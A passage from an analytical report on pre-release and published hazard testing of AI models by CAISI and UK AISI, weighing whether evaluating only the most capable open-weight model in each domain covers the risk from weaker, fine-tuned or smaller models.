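CAISI has formal agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). None of the six weakly tied developers is among them. But the agreements provide for sharing results with the developers confidentially, and NIST's list shows no public assessment of an individual American model since 2024. CAISI is therefore more likely to publish a report on a leading Chinese model than on an American one, though the American model's developer is more likely to receive findings it can act on before release.

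### Is it enough to test the strongest model?

With limited capacity, testing only the strongest open-weight model is a reasonable strategy. An attacker can download whichever model is most useful, so the danger in a given domain depends on the best one available. Write c(m, h) for the ability of model m in hazard h. If one model, s, is at least as capable as every other model in that hazard, then:

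c(m, h) ≤ c(s, h) for every available model m

If s is too weak to be dangerous, so are all the others, and one test is enough. For the list above, ten tests would have covered almost two and a half years, while testing every flagship would have required 33.

The argument holds only if s is the strongest in the particular hazard, not just overall. Rankings can vary even within cyber. CAISI found Opus 4.8 only 2.6 points behind GPT-5.5 at building exploits, a difference that could be due to chance, but 22 points behind on hacking puzzles. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but slightly behind it on the puzzles. Rankings in biology could differ more, since they depend on different knowledge and training data.

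Evaluators could respond by testing the leader in each domain. UK AISI already does something like this by choosing models for their likely cyber ability. For biology, evaluators would first need to run a cheap screening test on every flagship, then test the top few in more depth. No evaluator regularly publishes results from such a screen for new open-weight flagships.

Fine-tuning is a harder problem, because someone could train a weaker model until it overtook the leader that evaluators had tested. GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026), yet further training more than doubled its exploit score. A defender of the strategy can reply that the same training would usually improve the leader too, so it would probably stay ahead. Evaluators can also fine-tune the leader before testing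 it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to measure something closer to its maximum ability.

That reply assumes attackers can afford to train and run the leading model. Kimi K3 needs dozens of processors, while a small company or criminal group might be able to retrain a model a tenth of its size. Such an attacker is limited to the strongest model that fits their hardware, and testing K3 gives only a loose upper bound on what that model can do. Evaluators could address this by testing the leading model in each of two or three size classes.

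The strategy also depends on speed, because the leading model changes often. In 2026, GLM-5.2 followed V4 Pro after 53 days, Kimi K3 followed GLM-5.2 after 30, and GLM-5.3 followed K3 after 29. From V4 Pro's release on 24 April to 8 December, the leading model had no published hazard test for 29 to 42% of the time, counting from the dates the weights were released, or 51 to 64%, counting from the dates service began. No published test covered the biological capability of any of the leaders during that period.

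The leading model's score suggests that the models below it are safe only while the leader itself tests as weak. UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to do so. Once the leader is that capable, evaluators need to test more of the smaller and cheaper models to find out which can do the same things.
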